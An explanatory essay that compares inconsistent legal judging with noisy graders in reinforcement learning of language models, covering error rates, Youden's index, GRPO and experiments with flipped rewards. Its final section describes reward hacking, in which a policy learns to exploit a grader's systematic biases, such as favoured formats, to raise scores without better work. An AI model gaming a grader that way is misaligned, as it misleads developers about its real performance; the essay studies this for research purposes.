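*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) raises a related objection. Lawmakers often use open terms on purpose, and courts and the public work out the meaning over time through argument and appeal. A model that settles on one meaning cuts this process short in every case it handles. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often this happens, but C1 is a fair example. The examiners' disagreement exposed a gap in the marking regulation, which the Bar Council could now close. If the three models alone had marked the essay, their scores of 5.5, 6 and 5.5 would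 not have revealed the gap.

The candidate has less reason to value the disagreement, since the same essay could get a 1 or an 8 depending on the examiner. Differences between cases can't explain that gap, just as they couldn't for the judges who sentenced from identical files. But someone still has to decide how many points an essay should lose for the missing provision, and a model that gives every such essay about 5.5 has made that decision without the authority to make it.

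Legal systems differ in how much of this variation they accept. Nagl explains that German examination law lets each examiner set their own standards for a task, as long as they apply them equally to every script. The strict examiner's three marks would meet that requirement, and a stable model's marks might too. But German law also requires the examiner to read and evaluate each script personally, and to reconsider the mark if the candidate raises a substantiated objection.

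## What does inconsistent judging cost a legal system?

A law student whose essay gets a 1 instead of an 8 isn't helped when another examiner marks someone else's too generously. Likewise, in the earlier example of two felons who each deserved five years and received three and seven, the average sentence was right, but one felon still spent two extra years in prison. Noise also affects people who never go to court but have to guess what a court would do.

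### What a bail decision does to a defendant

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. More than 20% of inmates in American prisons and jails are waiting for trial, according to Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*. They studied Philadelphia and Miami, where chance largely determines which bail judge a defendant gets. This let them separate the effect of detention from the effect of existing differences between the defendants judges detain and those they release.

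In an invented example of this method, a severe and a lenient judge each receive 1,000 comparable defendants. The severe judge detains 600 and the lenient judge 500, and trial courts later convict 520 of the severe judge's defendants and 510 of the lenient judge's. The groups differ only in the 100 extra detentions, so those must have caused the 10 extra convictions. For these 100 people, detention raised the chance of conviction by 10 percentage points. Economists call them marginal defendants because their detention depended on which judge they got.

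The calculation assumes that the severe judge would detain everyone the lenient judge would, and pattern noise can break this assumption. Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, found that a person charged with shoplifting was 30 percentage points more likely to go to jail if their case was heard by the magistrate who was strictest on that charge rather than the most lenient one. But the magistrate who was most lenient on shoplifting was the strictest on robbery. Stevenson therefore used the variation in each magistrate's strictness across types of charge, as well as the differences between magistrates.

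Detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 percentage points in Stevenson's study, where the average conviction rate was 50%. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang also found that detention increased convictions, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. They suggest that detention weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations. Dobbie and Yang (2021) report that detention also made marginal defendants nearly 10 percentage points less likely to be employed.

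A lenient decision can also be a harmful mistake, because releasing a defendant carries risks for other people. An earlier draft by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) reports that detention reduced both pretrial crime and missed court dates, although neither that draft nor the later version found a net effect on future crime.

These studies measure the effect of detention, not the effect of noise. Suppose judges disagree about 100 defendants and detain 50 of them, and who is detained depends on which judge hears the case. If one in ten detainees loses a job as a result, about five people lose their jobs. A uniform rule that detained 50 of the same 100 would also lead to about five job losses, but it could prevent more harm by detaining the 50 most likely to commit a crime or miss their trial. Noise reduces the benefit of detention because judges detain some people who pose less risk than others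 they release.

For this reason, the strongest complaint about noise in bail is that some people lose their jobs because of which judge was on duty, rather than that noise increases the total number of jobs lost. Another defendant's lucky release does not help them.

### Treating like cases alike

The usual complaint about inconsistent judging is that it treats people unequally, which violates an old principle of justice that courts should treat like cases alike. In 1982 the legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* that this principle has no content of its own.

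*Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (Burton, 1982) sets out Westen's argument about the principle that like people should be treated alike. The principle can't require people to be alike in every respect, because no two people are, and it can't require likeness in just any respect, because courts would then have to treat everyone the same. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter, and courts need a rule to determine which those are. Once a court has that rule, it can apply it to each case, so talk of equality adds nothing. Westen thought such talk also caused confusion.

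Burton replies that rules are empty in the same sense. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but if a state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, those words don't show whether hanging an effigy counts as speech. A court has to decide whether it is more like criticizing the governor in public or hanging a person. Applying the constitutional rule requires comparing cases, so anyone who rejects equality for being empty would have to reject rules as well.

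This is a good answer to the claim that courts could do without comparison, but it doesn't help much with noise. Two judges can in good faith compare the effigy with different things, and the principle "treat like cases alike" gives no way to decide which of them is right.

Another reply is that equality has some content of its own. Peters agrees with Westen that the traditional principle of equality is a tautology, but identifies a different principle, under which how a court treated one person is itself a reason to treat a similar person the same way. Suppose the correct sentence for a crime is five years, but the court has mistakenly given everyone so far three. The rule requires five years for the next offender, while equality favours three, so equality cannot just restate the rule. *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, a philosophical paper on equality before the law, uses the possibility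 of such conflicts to reject the charge that equality is empty.

The same paper nevertheless concludes that the principle is false. If the court had mistakenly given everyone seven years, the principle would make equality a reason to give the next offender seven as well. The paper finds it implausible that there could be any reason to repeat an injustice just because others have suffered it. It also considers a case from the legal philosopher Alfonso Ruiz Miguel that points the other way. The rules require an office to deliver certificates a day after the application, but the staff usually produce them within five minutes. After arguing with one applicant, an official makes him come back the next day. The official has followed the rules, but most people would think the applicant has a fair complaint. However, the official's irritation, rather than the inequality, may be what seems wrong.

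Equality is least useful as a guide when similar cases are treated most inconsistently. According to the paper, the reason to follow earlier treatment grows with the share of similar cases that received it. In 1974, fifty federal judges sentenced the same extortion case and disagreed so much that another judge would have found no settled practice to follow. Equality can be a reason to object to such disagreement, but courts need another basis for deciding which sentence to settle on.

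### A lottery with equal odds

The complaint is hardest to explain when the law allows a range of sentences. If any term from three to seven years is lawful, an offender who gets seven can complain only that someone else got three. A defender of the system could reply that both offenders faced the same random draw of judges.

The philosopher David Lewis examined a similar defence in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). He asked why the law punishes attempted murder much less severely than murder. Two people who shoot with the same intent and aim are equally wicked and dangerous, even if, by luck, only one of them kills.

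Lewis proposed seeing the practice as a lottery. In his example, a court punishes every attempt, successful or not, by making the criminal draw a straw. If the victim faced an 80% risk of death, eight straws in ten mean execution. Lewis then changed the procedure in small steps. First, an official draws before the trial, and the losers die while the winners get a short prison term. Next, a re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws. Finally, the crime itself serves as the draw, and the criminal loses if the victim dies, which is the existing practice. Lewis argued that none of these steps makes a difference to justice, so if the straw lottery is unjust, the existing law is too.

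Lewis set out the case for and against the lottery as a dialogue. The defender says that everyone faces the same odds, and that any inequality afterwards is due to luck. The critic answers that the court chose to subject people to luck. The defender points out that people already accept lotteries as fair for sharing out things that cannot easily be divided. Lewis thought that the defender was winning the argument but that justice was somehow on the critic's side. He wrote of the existing practice, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

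The defence is weaker for the random assignment of judges than for Lewis's lottery. The odds in his lottery depend on the danger the criminal created, whereas the odds in a real court depend on which judges sit there. An offender in Philadelphia, for example, faces a wider spread of sentences than one in Oklahoma City. Prison terms are also easy to divide, so a court that can give two offenders five years each does not need to draw lots to give one three years and the other seven.

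Equal chances don't always amount to equal treatment. Pomona College class notes on Lewis's paper use voting as an example. If a country drew lots to decide which 60% of its citizens could vote, everyone would have the same chance, but not the equal right to vote that democracies promise. The notes also record a student's suggestion that punishment might be different because it is expensive and a society might have to ration it. The need to ration could justify a lottery over which offenders to punish at all, but it is a poor reason for giving one offender seven years and another three.

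Random assignment prevents favouritism, since nobody can reserve the lenient judge for a friend. That is a good reason to assign cases at random when judges differ, but it doesn't justify the differences.

### How uncertainty changes behaviour

Unpredictable rulings can also change what people do before any dispute begins. The standard analysis, Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), considers a business that must choose how careful to be without knowing exactly where a court will set the legal limit.

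Suppose a factory releases *x* tonnes of waste a year. Its profit before damages is 40*x* − *x*² thousand dollars, and the waste does *x*² thousand dollars of harm to the neighbours. Society does best when profit minus harm is largest, at 10 tonnes. Profit is then $300,000 and harm is $100,000, leaving $200,000.

If the factory exceeds the legal limit, it pays for all the harm it caused, including harm from the waste within the limit. If the factory knows the limit is 10 tonnes, it releases exactly 10 and keeps its profit of 300. Releasing 11 would raise its profit to 319, but the factory would then owe 121.

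Now suppose the factory doesn't know the limit. With small uncertainty, the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 8 and 12 tonnes. With large uncertainty, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 tonnes. Both ranges are centred on 10, so the court has no bias towards strictness or leniency. The factory's expected profit is its profit before damages minus the harm multiplied by the chance of liability.

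| Waste (tonnes) | Profit before damages | Harm | Chance of liability, small uncertainty | Expected profit, small uncertainty | Chance of liability, large uncertainty | Expected profit, large uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 64 | 0% | 256.0 | 40% | 230.4 |
| 9 | 279 | 81 | 25% | **258.8** | 45% | 242.6 |
| 10 | 300 | 100 | 50% | 250.0 | 50% | 250.0 |
| 11 | 319 | 121 | 75% | 228.3 | 55% | **252.5** |
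| 12 | 336 | 144 | 100% | 192.0 | 60% | 249.6 |

When uncertainty is small, the factory does best at 9 tonnes, which is more care than society needs, but when uncertainty is large it does best at about 11 tonnes, which is too little care.

Two opposing incentives explain this. A factory that may escape liability doesn't expect to pay for all the harm it does, which encourages it to release more waste. But it can also improve its chance of paying nothing by releasing less. When uncertainty is small, cutting waste from 10 to 9 tonnes lowers the chance of liability from 50% to 25%. The factory loses 21 in profit but saves 29.75 in expected damages. When uncertainty is large, cutting waste from 11 to 10 tonnes lowers the chance of liability by only 5 percentage points. The factory then loses 19 in profit and saves only 16.55 in expected damages.

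Calfee and Craswell express this as a general formula. Let *x*\* be the socially best level, *L* the harm and *F* the chance of liability, and let *L*′ and *F*′ be the rates at which they rise with *x*. At *x*\*, a small increase in *x* changes the expected profit at the rate

[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

The first term is the extra harm the factory can expect to avoid paying for, and the second is the cost of a higher chance of having to pay for everything. In the example, small uncertainty gives 0.5 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −15, so the factory gains by releasing less than 10 tonnes. Large uncertainty gives 0.5 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, so it gains by releasing more.

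Unbiased errors therefore don't cancel out in their effect on behaviour, just as they don't cancel out for the people a court sentences. Some earlier writers had suggested that only biased errors would affect incentives.

The result depends on how courts calculate damages. If the factory had to pay only for the harm above the limit, a slight violation would cost it almost nothing, and it would have little reason to stay well below the limit. Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty then leads only to too little care. Under the full-damages rule, risk aversion leads to more care, because a cautious owner will pay more to avoid liability.

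In principle, a court could correct the incentives by changing the damages. The older advice was to divide the penalty by the chance of having to pay it, which would mean doubling the damages in this example. Doubling is wrong at both levels of uncertainty under Calfee and Craswell's full-damages rule, and courts should instead award about 57% of the harm when uncertainty is small and about 133% when it is large. But to set these awards, a court would need to know how other courts' decisions are distributed, and it rarely does.

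The model covers any uncertainty about the limit, and differences between judges are only one source of it. A new law may be unclear to everyone until a higher court interprets it, which reduces the uncertainty. If judges disagree about what is reasonable, the uncertainty can persist for as long as cases go to different judges.

The theory also doesn't show which effect is more common in practice. *Probabilistic Compliance* says this ambiguous result has remained largely undeveloped. It proposes a different framework, in which less uncertainty tends to produce more compliance and greater private gains.

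Businesses may dislike uncertainty even when it hardly changes their behaviour. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov explain that a firm gains little from adjusting its level of care but loses much more from the higher chance of a regulator's disapproval. They say this is why large companies lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. In a 2017 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, they add that uncertainty harms firms when authorities are more likely to pursue larger violations.

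The factory shows the same pattern. Its expected profit falls from 300 to about 259 under small uncertainty and to about 252 under large uncertainty. Society loses only 2 in either case, because profit minus harm is 198 at both 9 and 11 tonnes. The neighbours gain nearly all of what the factory loses, through damages and, under small uncertainty, less pollution. A company's complaint about unpredictable courts is therefore weak evidence that society loses much.

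### Settlements, appeals and the choice of court

Most civil disputes end without a judgment, because both sides can save money by settling. The economist William Landes set out the basic reasoning in 1971. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning, the plaintiff will accept anything above $35,000 and the defendant will pay anything up to $65,000, so they can settle for any amount in between. If the plaintiff expects a 70% chance of winning and the defendant puts it at 30%, the plaintiff wants at least $55,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $45,000, so they go to trial.

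Inconsistent judging can prevent settlements by making it easier for each side to be optimistic about its chances. But uncertainty that both sides assess in the same way does not prevent a deal, and it may encourage one if they dislike risk. Once lawyers know which judge has the case, they can also take that judge's record into account. If a plaintiff with a $100,000 claim has a 60% chance of winning before one judge and a 40% chance before another, the case may settle for $60,000 with the first judge and $40,000 with the second. Court records of judgments would not show this inequality because neither judge would have ruled on the claim.

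Noise can also lead to more appeals. If an appeal costs $10,000 and would win back $100,000, it is worth trying whenever the chance of success exceeds 10%. Losing parties are more likely to see such a chance if they think another judge would have decided differently. Some of these appeals correct mistakes. In 1995 the economist Steven Shavell argued that appeals can do this inexpensively, because people who know that the court got their case wrong have the most reason to pay for one. This works less well if the appeal judges also disagree with each other, because the result then depends partly on which judges hear the appeal. Appeals also do little about differences within the range of decisions that the law permits.

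When the parties know how judges differ and can choose where to file, they may forum shop, or pick the court most likely to favour them. For example, Alan Albright, the only district judge in Waco, Texas, received almost a quarter of new US patent suits in 2021. A company that filed in Waco knew he would hear its case. In July 2022, the chief judge of the district began assigning Waco's new patent cases at random among twelve judges.

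Companies had reasons besides a friendly judge for choosing Waco. Albright had been a patent lawyer and set early trial dates, and a fast court with an expert judge can be good for everyone. However, plaintiffs choose where to sue, so they gain most from having a choice of courts. In *Forum Selling* (2016), the legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Greg Reilly argued that some courts shape their procedures to attract plaintiffs. Forum shopping also undermines the argument that inconsistent judging is fair because everyone faces the same odds, since people with good lawyers can improve theirs.

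### Trust

There is little direct evidence that people lose trust in courts that decide like cases differently, though it seems natural that they would. In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. How fair they thought the procedure was depended on things such as whether they had a chance to explain their side and whether officials seemed honest and unbiased. Whether other people had received the same treatment mattered much less.

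One likely reason is that defendants seldom know how another judge would have decided their case. If so, noise may do little damage to trust as long as it stays hidden, and publishing figures on individual judges could reduce trust in a court even if it is as consistent as before. That would be a poor reason to keep the figures secret, since noise harms defendants whether or not they know about it.

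General surveys are no better as evidence. Gallup found that Americans' confidence in their courts fell from 59% in 2020 to 35% in 2024. Differences between trial judges existed long before 2020, so they can hardly explain such a sudden fall.

### What it costs to reduce noise

Making judges more consistent takes money and time. According to a legal encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, more precise laws tend to cost more for governments to make, people to interpret and officials to apply. Very complicated details may also have no effect, because people may not think they are worth learning. Having three judges decide each case instead of one takes roughly three times as many hours of judges' work, so defendants in jail will wait longer for their trials unless the court hires more judges.

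Some ways of removing noise would cause more harm than the noise does. If every bail judge were as strict as the strictest one, a defendant's detention would no longer depend on which judge heard the case. But the court would detain all 100 people in the earlier example instead of 50, and about ten would lose their jobs instead of five.

The size of the benefit also matters. In the factory example, a perfectly clear limit would benefit society by only $2,000 a year. If writing and enforcing it cost more than that, better compliance alone would not justify the expense. A precise rule in criminal sentencing could cost just as much to write, but it might spare some offenders years in prison.

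## What do random grading errors do to a model in training?

A wrong bail decision harms a particular person, whereas a wrong grade in training pushes the policy slightly in the wrong direction while thousands of other grades push it too, and only the sum matters. Errors can cancel in that sum if they are random, meaning that they depend on nothing in the answer except whether it is right. Errors tied to a format or a word may not cancel, because the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

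### Why the signal shrinks

Suppose a grader gives every answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. It passes a share *a* of the wrong answers (false positives) and fails a share *b* of the right ones (false negatives). A wrong answer then earns *a* on average and a right answer earns 1 − *b*. If the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

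expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove this relation and build on it. Training compares each answer with the average of its group. If a share *p* of the group's answers is right, that average is *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*, and subtracting it removes the constant *a*:

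expected reward − group average = (1 − a − b) × (true reward − p)

The bracket on the right is what a perfect grader would give. Random errors multiply it by J = 1 − *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's index. J equals the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass.

If J is above 0, right answers still get higher rewards than wrong ones on average, and training makes them more likely. If J is 0, as with a grader that tosses a coin or passes every answer, the rewards contain no information about correctness and the policy drifts. If J is below 0, wrong answers get higher rewards on average and training makes the policy worse.

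### What 20% errors cost

If a grader misjudges 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers, J is 0.6. Suppose the policy can use two methods on a problem, one that succeeds 55% of the time and one that succeeds 45% of the time. With a perfect grader, their pass rates would differ by 10 percentage points. This grader passes 53% of answers from the first method and 47% from the second, a difference of 6 points.

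The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance variation, which is about the same size in both cases because the pass rates are all near one half. The number of answers needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting the smaller gap as reliably takes (10/6)² ≈ 2.8 times as many answers with the noisy grader.

Random grading errors slow training more on hard questions. When only 10% of answers are right, a perfect grader's rewards vary little because nearly all of them are 0. If the grader gets 20% of its grades wrong at random, 26% of answers pass and the variance of the rewards roughly doubles. The policy then needs about six times as many samples as it would with a perfect grader, although J is still 0.6.

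### Where the simple result breaks

The derivation only subtracts the group average, but group relative policy optimisation also divides by the spread of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large groups, this division changes the gap between right and wrong answers from J to J divided by the spread. This can change the size of the gap but not its sign. At a success rate of 50%, a 20% error rate leaves the spread unchanged, so the gap falls to 60% of its error-free value. At a success rate of 10%, the same error rate raises the spread from 0.30 to 0.44, and the gap falls to 41% of its error-free value.

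The training algorithm also limits, or clips, how far a single step can change the policy. Rad and colleagues find that clipping hardly matters when the steps are very small. With larger steps, a signal 0.6 times as strong doesn't necessarily produce a change 0.6 times as large.

A third complication is that real training runs have a fixed budget. Rad and colleagues predict that with J above 0, errors change only the speed of learning, so a policy trained for long enough reaches the same accuracy as it would with perfect grades. But if errors slow learning, the policy will be less accurate when the budget runs out.

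Extra training can't always make up for random grading errors. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as a KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with this penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. Rewards move the model towards right answers, while the penalty keeps it close to the original. Errors weaken the effect of the rewards but not of the penalty, so the model improves less before the two balance. By the paper's formula, if the original model is right 30% of the time and the penalty is strong (a weight of 2), training settles at 54% accuracy with perfect grades and 44% when 20% of grades are wrong.

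### A test with known error rates

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They treated unit test results as correct and then flipped them at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Solved after training |
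|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts, but its speed fits the theory less well. A J of −0.1 should worsen the policy more slowly than a J of 0.3 improves it, yet it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written overlong answers, which the software cut off and scored 0. Some of those answers might have been right, so J may have been lower than intended.

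The runs were also too short, at two passes through the training problems, to confirm that noisy and perfect grades lead to the same final accuracy, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that false positives did more damage than false negatives. The spread of the rewards may explain why. At the start, a grader that fails 70% of right answers passes about 4% of all answers, all of them correct. A grader that passes 70% of wrong answers passes about 74% of all answers, most of them wrong. The spread is 0.19 for the first grader and 0.44 for the second, so dividing by the spread leaves the first grader's signal more than twice as strong. Rad and colleagues link the difference to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training. Under their formula for that stage, however, the grader with no false negatives should do better. It did worse in these runs, which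 ended long before that stage.

### Errors on a whole question or on a single answer

Random errors can affect each answer separately or every answer to a question at once. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* by flipping the rewards for every answer to some questions. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), gives the main results. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% with no flipping. This is a small loss given that J was only 0.2. With 50% flipped, where J is 0, the model learned nothing.

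Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed when the grades on 30% of questions were flipped. J was 0.4, which predicts slower learning but no collapse, so a positive J doesn't guarantee that a model will train successfully.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the reward for each answer was the share of tests it passed. The researchers made 10% of the test results wrong in different ways. The table shows the best score each model reached on 90 other problems, as a percentage of the maximum.

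| Where the errors fell | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All tests, for all 16 answers | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test, for all 16 answers | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All tests, for one answer | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One test, for one answer | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Errors on single answers lowered performance by three to five points, compared with about a point or less for errors shared by the whole group. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

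Shared errors, which flip every grade in a group, might do less harm than separate errors because each answer is scored relative to the others in its group. If four answers should earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, a shared error gives them 0, 1, 1 and 1. The advantages should be 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others, and the error reverses their signs. If 10% of groups have a shared error, nine groups train the policy in the right direction for every one that trains it in the wrong direction. If errors instead affect each of 16 answers separately at the same rate, 81% of groups contain at least one wrong grade.

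The difference is largest when all 16 answers in a group are correct. A shared flip fails all of them, so their scores stay equal and the policy learns nothing from them. An error that fails only one gives that answer an advantage of −3.9, which pushes the policy strongly away from a correct answer. These pushes cancel on average because the error is equally likely to hit any of the answers, but they make the updates much noisier. They also become more common as the policy improves. Plesner and colleagues warn that this kind of algebra doesn't prove which errors lead to better models.

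Plesner and colleagues tested shared flips by training Qwen3 8B several times at each error rate. With error rates up to 20%, the score averaged over two late checkpoints stayed within one point of the 89.0 reached without added errors. At 30%, it was two points lower. The confidence intervals are wide. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 90 problems. The results are therefore consistent with either no harm or a loss of several points.

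At 40% the best score was about 8 points lower. At 50% it was 30 points lower but still above the starting score of 48.7, even though J was 0. The reward included a penalty for answers without a properly marked code block, which the flips did not change, so the policy could still learn to format its answers.

Real grading errors are often partly shared across answers to a question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of answer checkers in which failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though the question's difficulty may explain part of this. But a real fault seldom reverses every grade. If the answer key is wrong, the checker fails the right answers and passes those that match the mistake, but it still correctly fails the other wrong answers.

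### Larger losses and attempts to correct them

El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped rewards at random and, according to Gupta and Joshi, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Some of the damage may come from the training method. The runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, both of which turn slow learning into lower final accuracy, and they did not use clipping. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, the noisy run improved by about 6 points.

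A developer who knows *a* and *b* can try to undo the errors. Cai and colleagues subtract *a* from each reward and divide by J, which makes the average reward correct. When *a* and *b* are both 20%, a pass becomes 1.33 and a fail becomes −0.33. This doesn't recover the lost information, and the corrected rewards vary more as J gets smaller. In group relative training, applying the correction before comparing the answers would have no effect, because subtracting the average and dividing by the spread would cancel it. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the training step.

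El Mansouri and colleagues report that their correction for grading errors raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code when they used existing reward models as graders. To use such a correction, a developer first has to estimate the grader's error rates from answers whose correctness is known.

### Can a model learn from random rewards?

If J is 0, the policy can't learn from the rewards which answers are right. In 2025, however, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen models got better at maths when trained with random or deliberately incorrect rewards. Zhu and Kang replied in 2026 with *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi report that training entirely on a model's own wrong answers lowered scores on a standard maths test by 9 points, and that smaller shares of such labels lowered them less. They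 also found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were right, so the training data were less noisy than they seemed.

The choice of model and task explains part of the disagreement. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped only when a model was already well suited to the task. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-7B still did reasonably well on maths, while Llama 3.1 8B didn't improve, and neither model improved on difficult logic puzzles. Qwen may have seen the test questions before, but that can't be the whole explanation, since random rewards also improved both models on some tasks that showed no sign of leaked questions.

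*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar split with wrong answer keys. For a chosen share of 2,048 questions, it replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer, so the errors were not random. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost all the keys were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new questions, which suggests that they had memorised the wrong answers.

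This doesn't contradict the theory. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so any improvement must come from something else in the training. Clipping is one candidate, because it can strengthen habits the model already has. If the model usually reasons well, strengthening that habit will make it look as if the model has learned from the rewards.

The dispute weakens the evidence that models tolerate noisy grades, because Rad and colleagues, Lv and colleagues, and Plesner and colleagues all relied heavily on Qwen models, which may improve for reasons unrelated to the grader. Including a run with J at 0 helps check for this. Rad and colleagues did so, and their model gained only 0.6 points, so the larger gains at higher values of J probably came from the grades.

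Naturally occurring errors fit the theory in at least one case. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies with unit tests that were too lenient but still had a J above 0. As predicted, the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow, falling in one of the three families tested and staying flat in the other two. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance.

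### Flipped preference labels

When a grader compares two answers, it errs by swapping the labels, marking the worse answer as better. If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, a grader with a position bias makes these swaps at random. The grader in the earlier example, which picked the first answer in 20% of pairs regardless of quality, was wrong in 10% of pairs when the order was random. If each label is wrong with probability *e*, then *a* = *b* = *e* and J = 1 − 2*e*, which is 0.8 for this grader.

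Many developers use such labels to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score. In the standard method, the difference between two answers' scores should equal the log-odds that the first one wins. If the first answer wins 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap in scores should be the natural log of 9, or about 2.20. The table shows how that gap changes when 10% of the labels are swapped.

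| True share of wins | Share in the labels | True gap in scores | Learned gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.0% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 70.0% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 82.0% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

The better answer still gets the higher score in every row, but the errors shrink the gap between scores. Large gaps shrink more than small ones, by a fifth in the first row and by more than half in the last. Training on these scores therefore penalizes a terrible answer less than it should. For pairs that are nearly even, the developer also needs about 1.6 times as many labels to reach the same precision.

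In practice, position flips are more common on hard pairs than on easy ones. Unless the two answers are tied, a verdict that changes when they swap places must be wrong in one of the two orders, so at least half of all flips become wrong labels. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tests by Feng and colleagues, that means at least 3.6% of labels are wrong for easy pairs and at least 12.5% for hard ones. The labels are therefore least reliable for close pairs, such as two answers from the same policy.

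Swapped labels in a stored dataset also stay the same each time the model trains on them. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors whenever a question came up again, so the errors on that question could cancel over time. Errors in stored labels can cancel only across similar pairs, and a large enough model may memorise the individual errors instead.

### Many grades or a single decision

If someone averages *n* decisions whose random errors are independent, the noise term in the mean squared error is divided by *n*:

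mean squared error = bias² + noise² / n

In the invented court with three judges, bias² was 4 and noise² was 28. The average of 100 sentences would have a squared error of 4.28, nearly all of it from bias. But each offender serves the sentence that one judge gave, so the full noise² of 28 applies.

Training depends much more on the average of many grades than on any single grade. In the runs by Plesner and colleagues, each step used 16 answers to each of 48 problems, so 260 steps used about 200,000 grades. A court with a 20% error rate in each direction would give one defendant in five the wrong verdict. In training, compensating for the same error rate takes about three times as many answers to questions of medium difficulty, which mainly requires more money and computing time.

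Averaging helps less with unusual questions, which may contribute only a few grades to a training run. It also doesn't remove bias, such as an error that recurs whenever an answer has a certain feature. When a model grades a person's exam only once, there are no other grades to average, so random errors don't cancel out for the candidate, just as they don't for a defendant in court.

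## When can a model learn to exploit a grader's errors?

Averaging many grades cancels random errors, but choosing the answer with the highest grade favors errors that raise scores. Suppose a developer has a model write 16 answers to a question, grades each once and keeps the one with the highest score. All 16 deserve a 7 out of 10, and the grader's scores vary around 7 with a standard deviation of 0.6, about what Yagubyan measured between runs of the same grader. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the 16 will be on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer will score about 8.1 even though it is no better than the other 15.

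Grading the chosen answer again shows what kind of error this was. If the scores varied because of occasion noise, the second score will be 7 on average. If they varied because the grader always overrates certain features, such as bulleted lists, the second score will be 8.1 again. If a share *s* of the variance is stable, the second score will be too high by 1.77 × *s* standard deviations on average. When *s* is one half, that is 0.53 points, and further regrading by the same grader will not reduce it.

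Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection thousands of times. Occasion noise favours different answers each time, so the policy can't learn to exploit it. But if the grader overrates the same feature every time, training makes that feature more common in the policy's answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a grader's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the grader's biases and noise. Reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher rewards without doing its task better, happens when training raises the bias term instead of the quality. Forum shopping depends on the same difference, since a plaintiff can choose a court with a reliably friendly judge but can't arrange to be heard on a day when a judge happens to be friendlier than usual.

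A grader's error is systematic if it is tied to a feature of the question or answer, such as its format or a word in it. The model being trained can learn to exploit the error if the error makes the grader accept wrong answers and the model can produce the feature often enough to learn to use it.

### An arithmetic checker with planted errors

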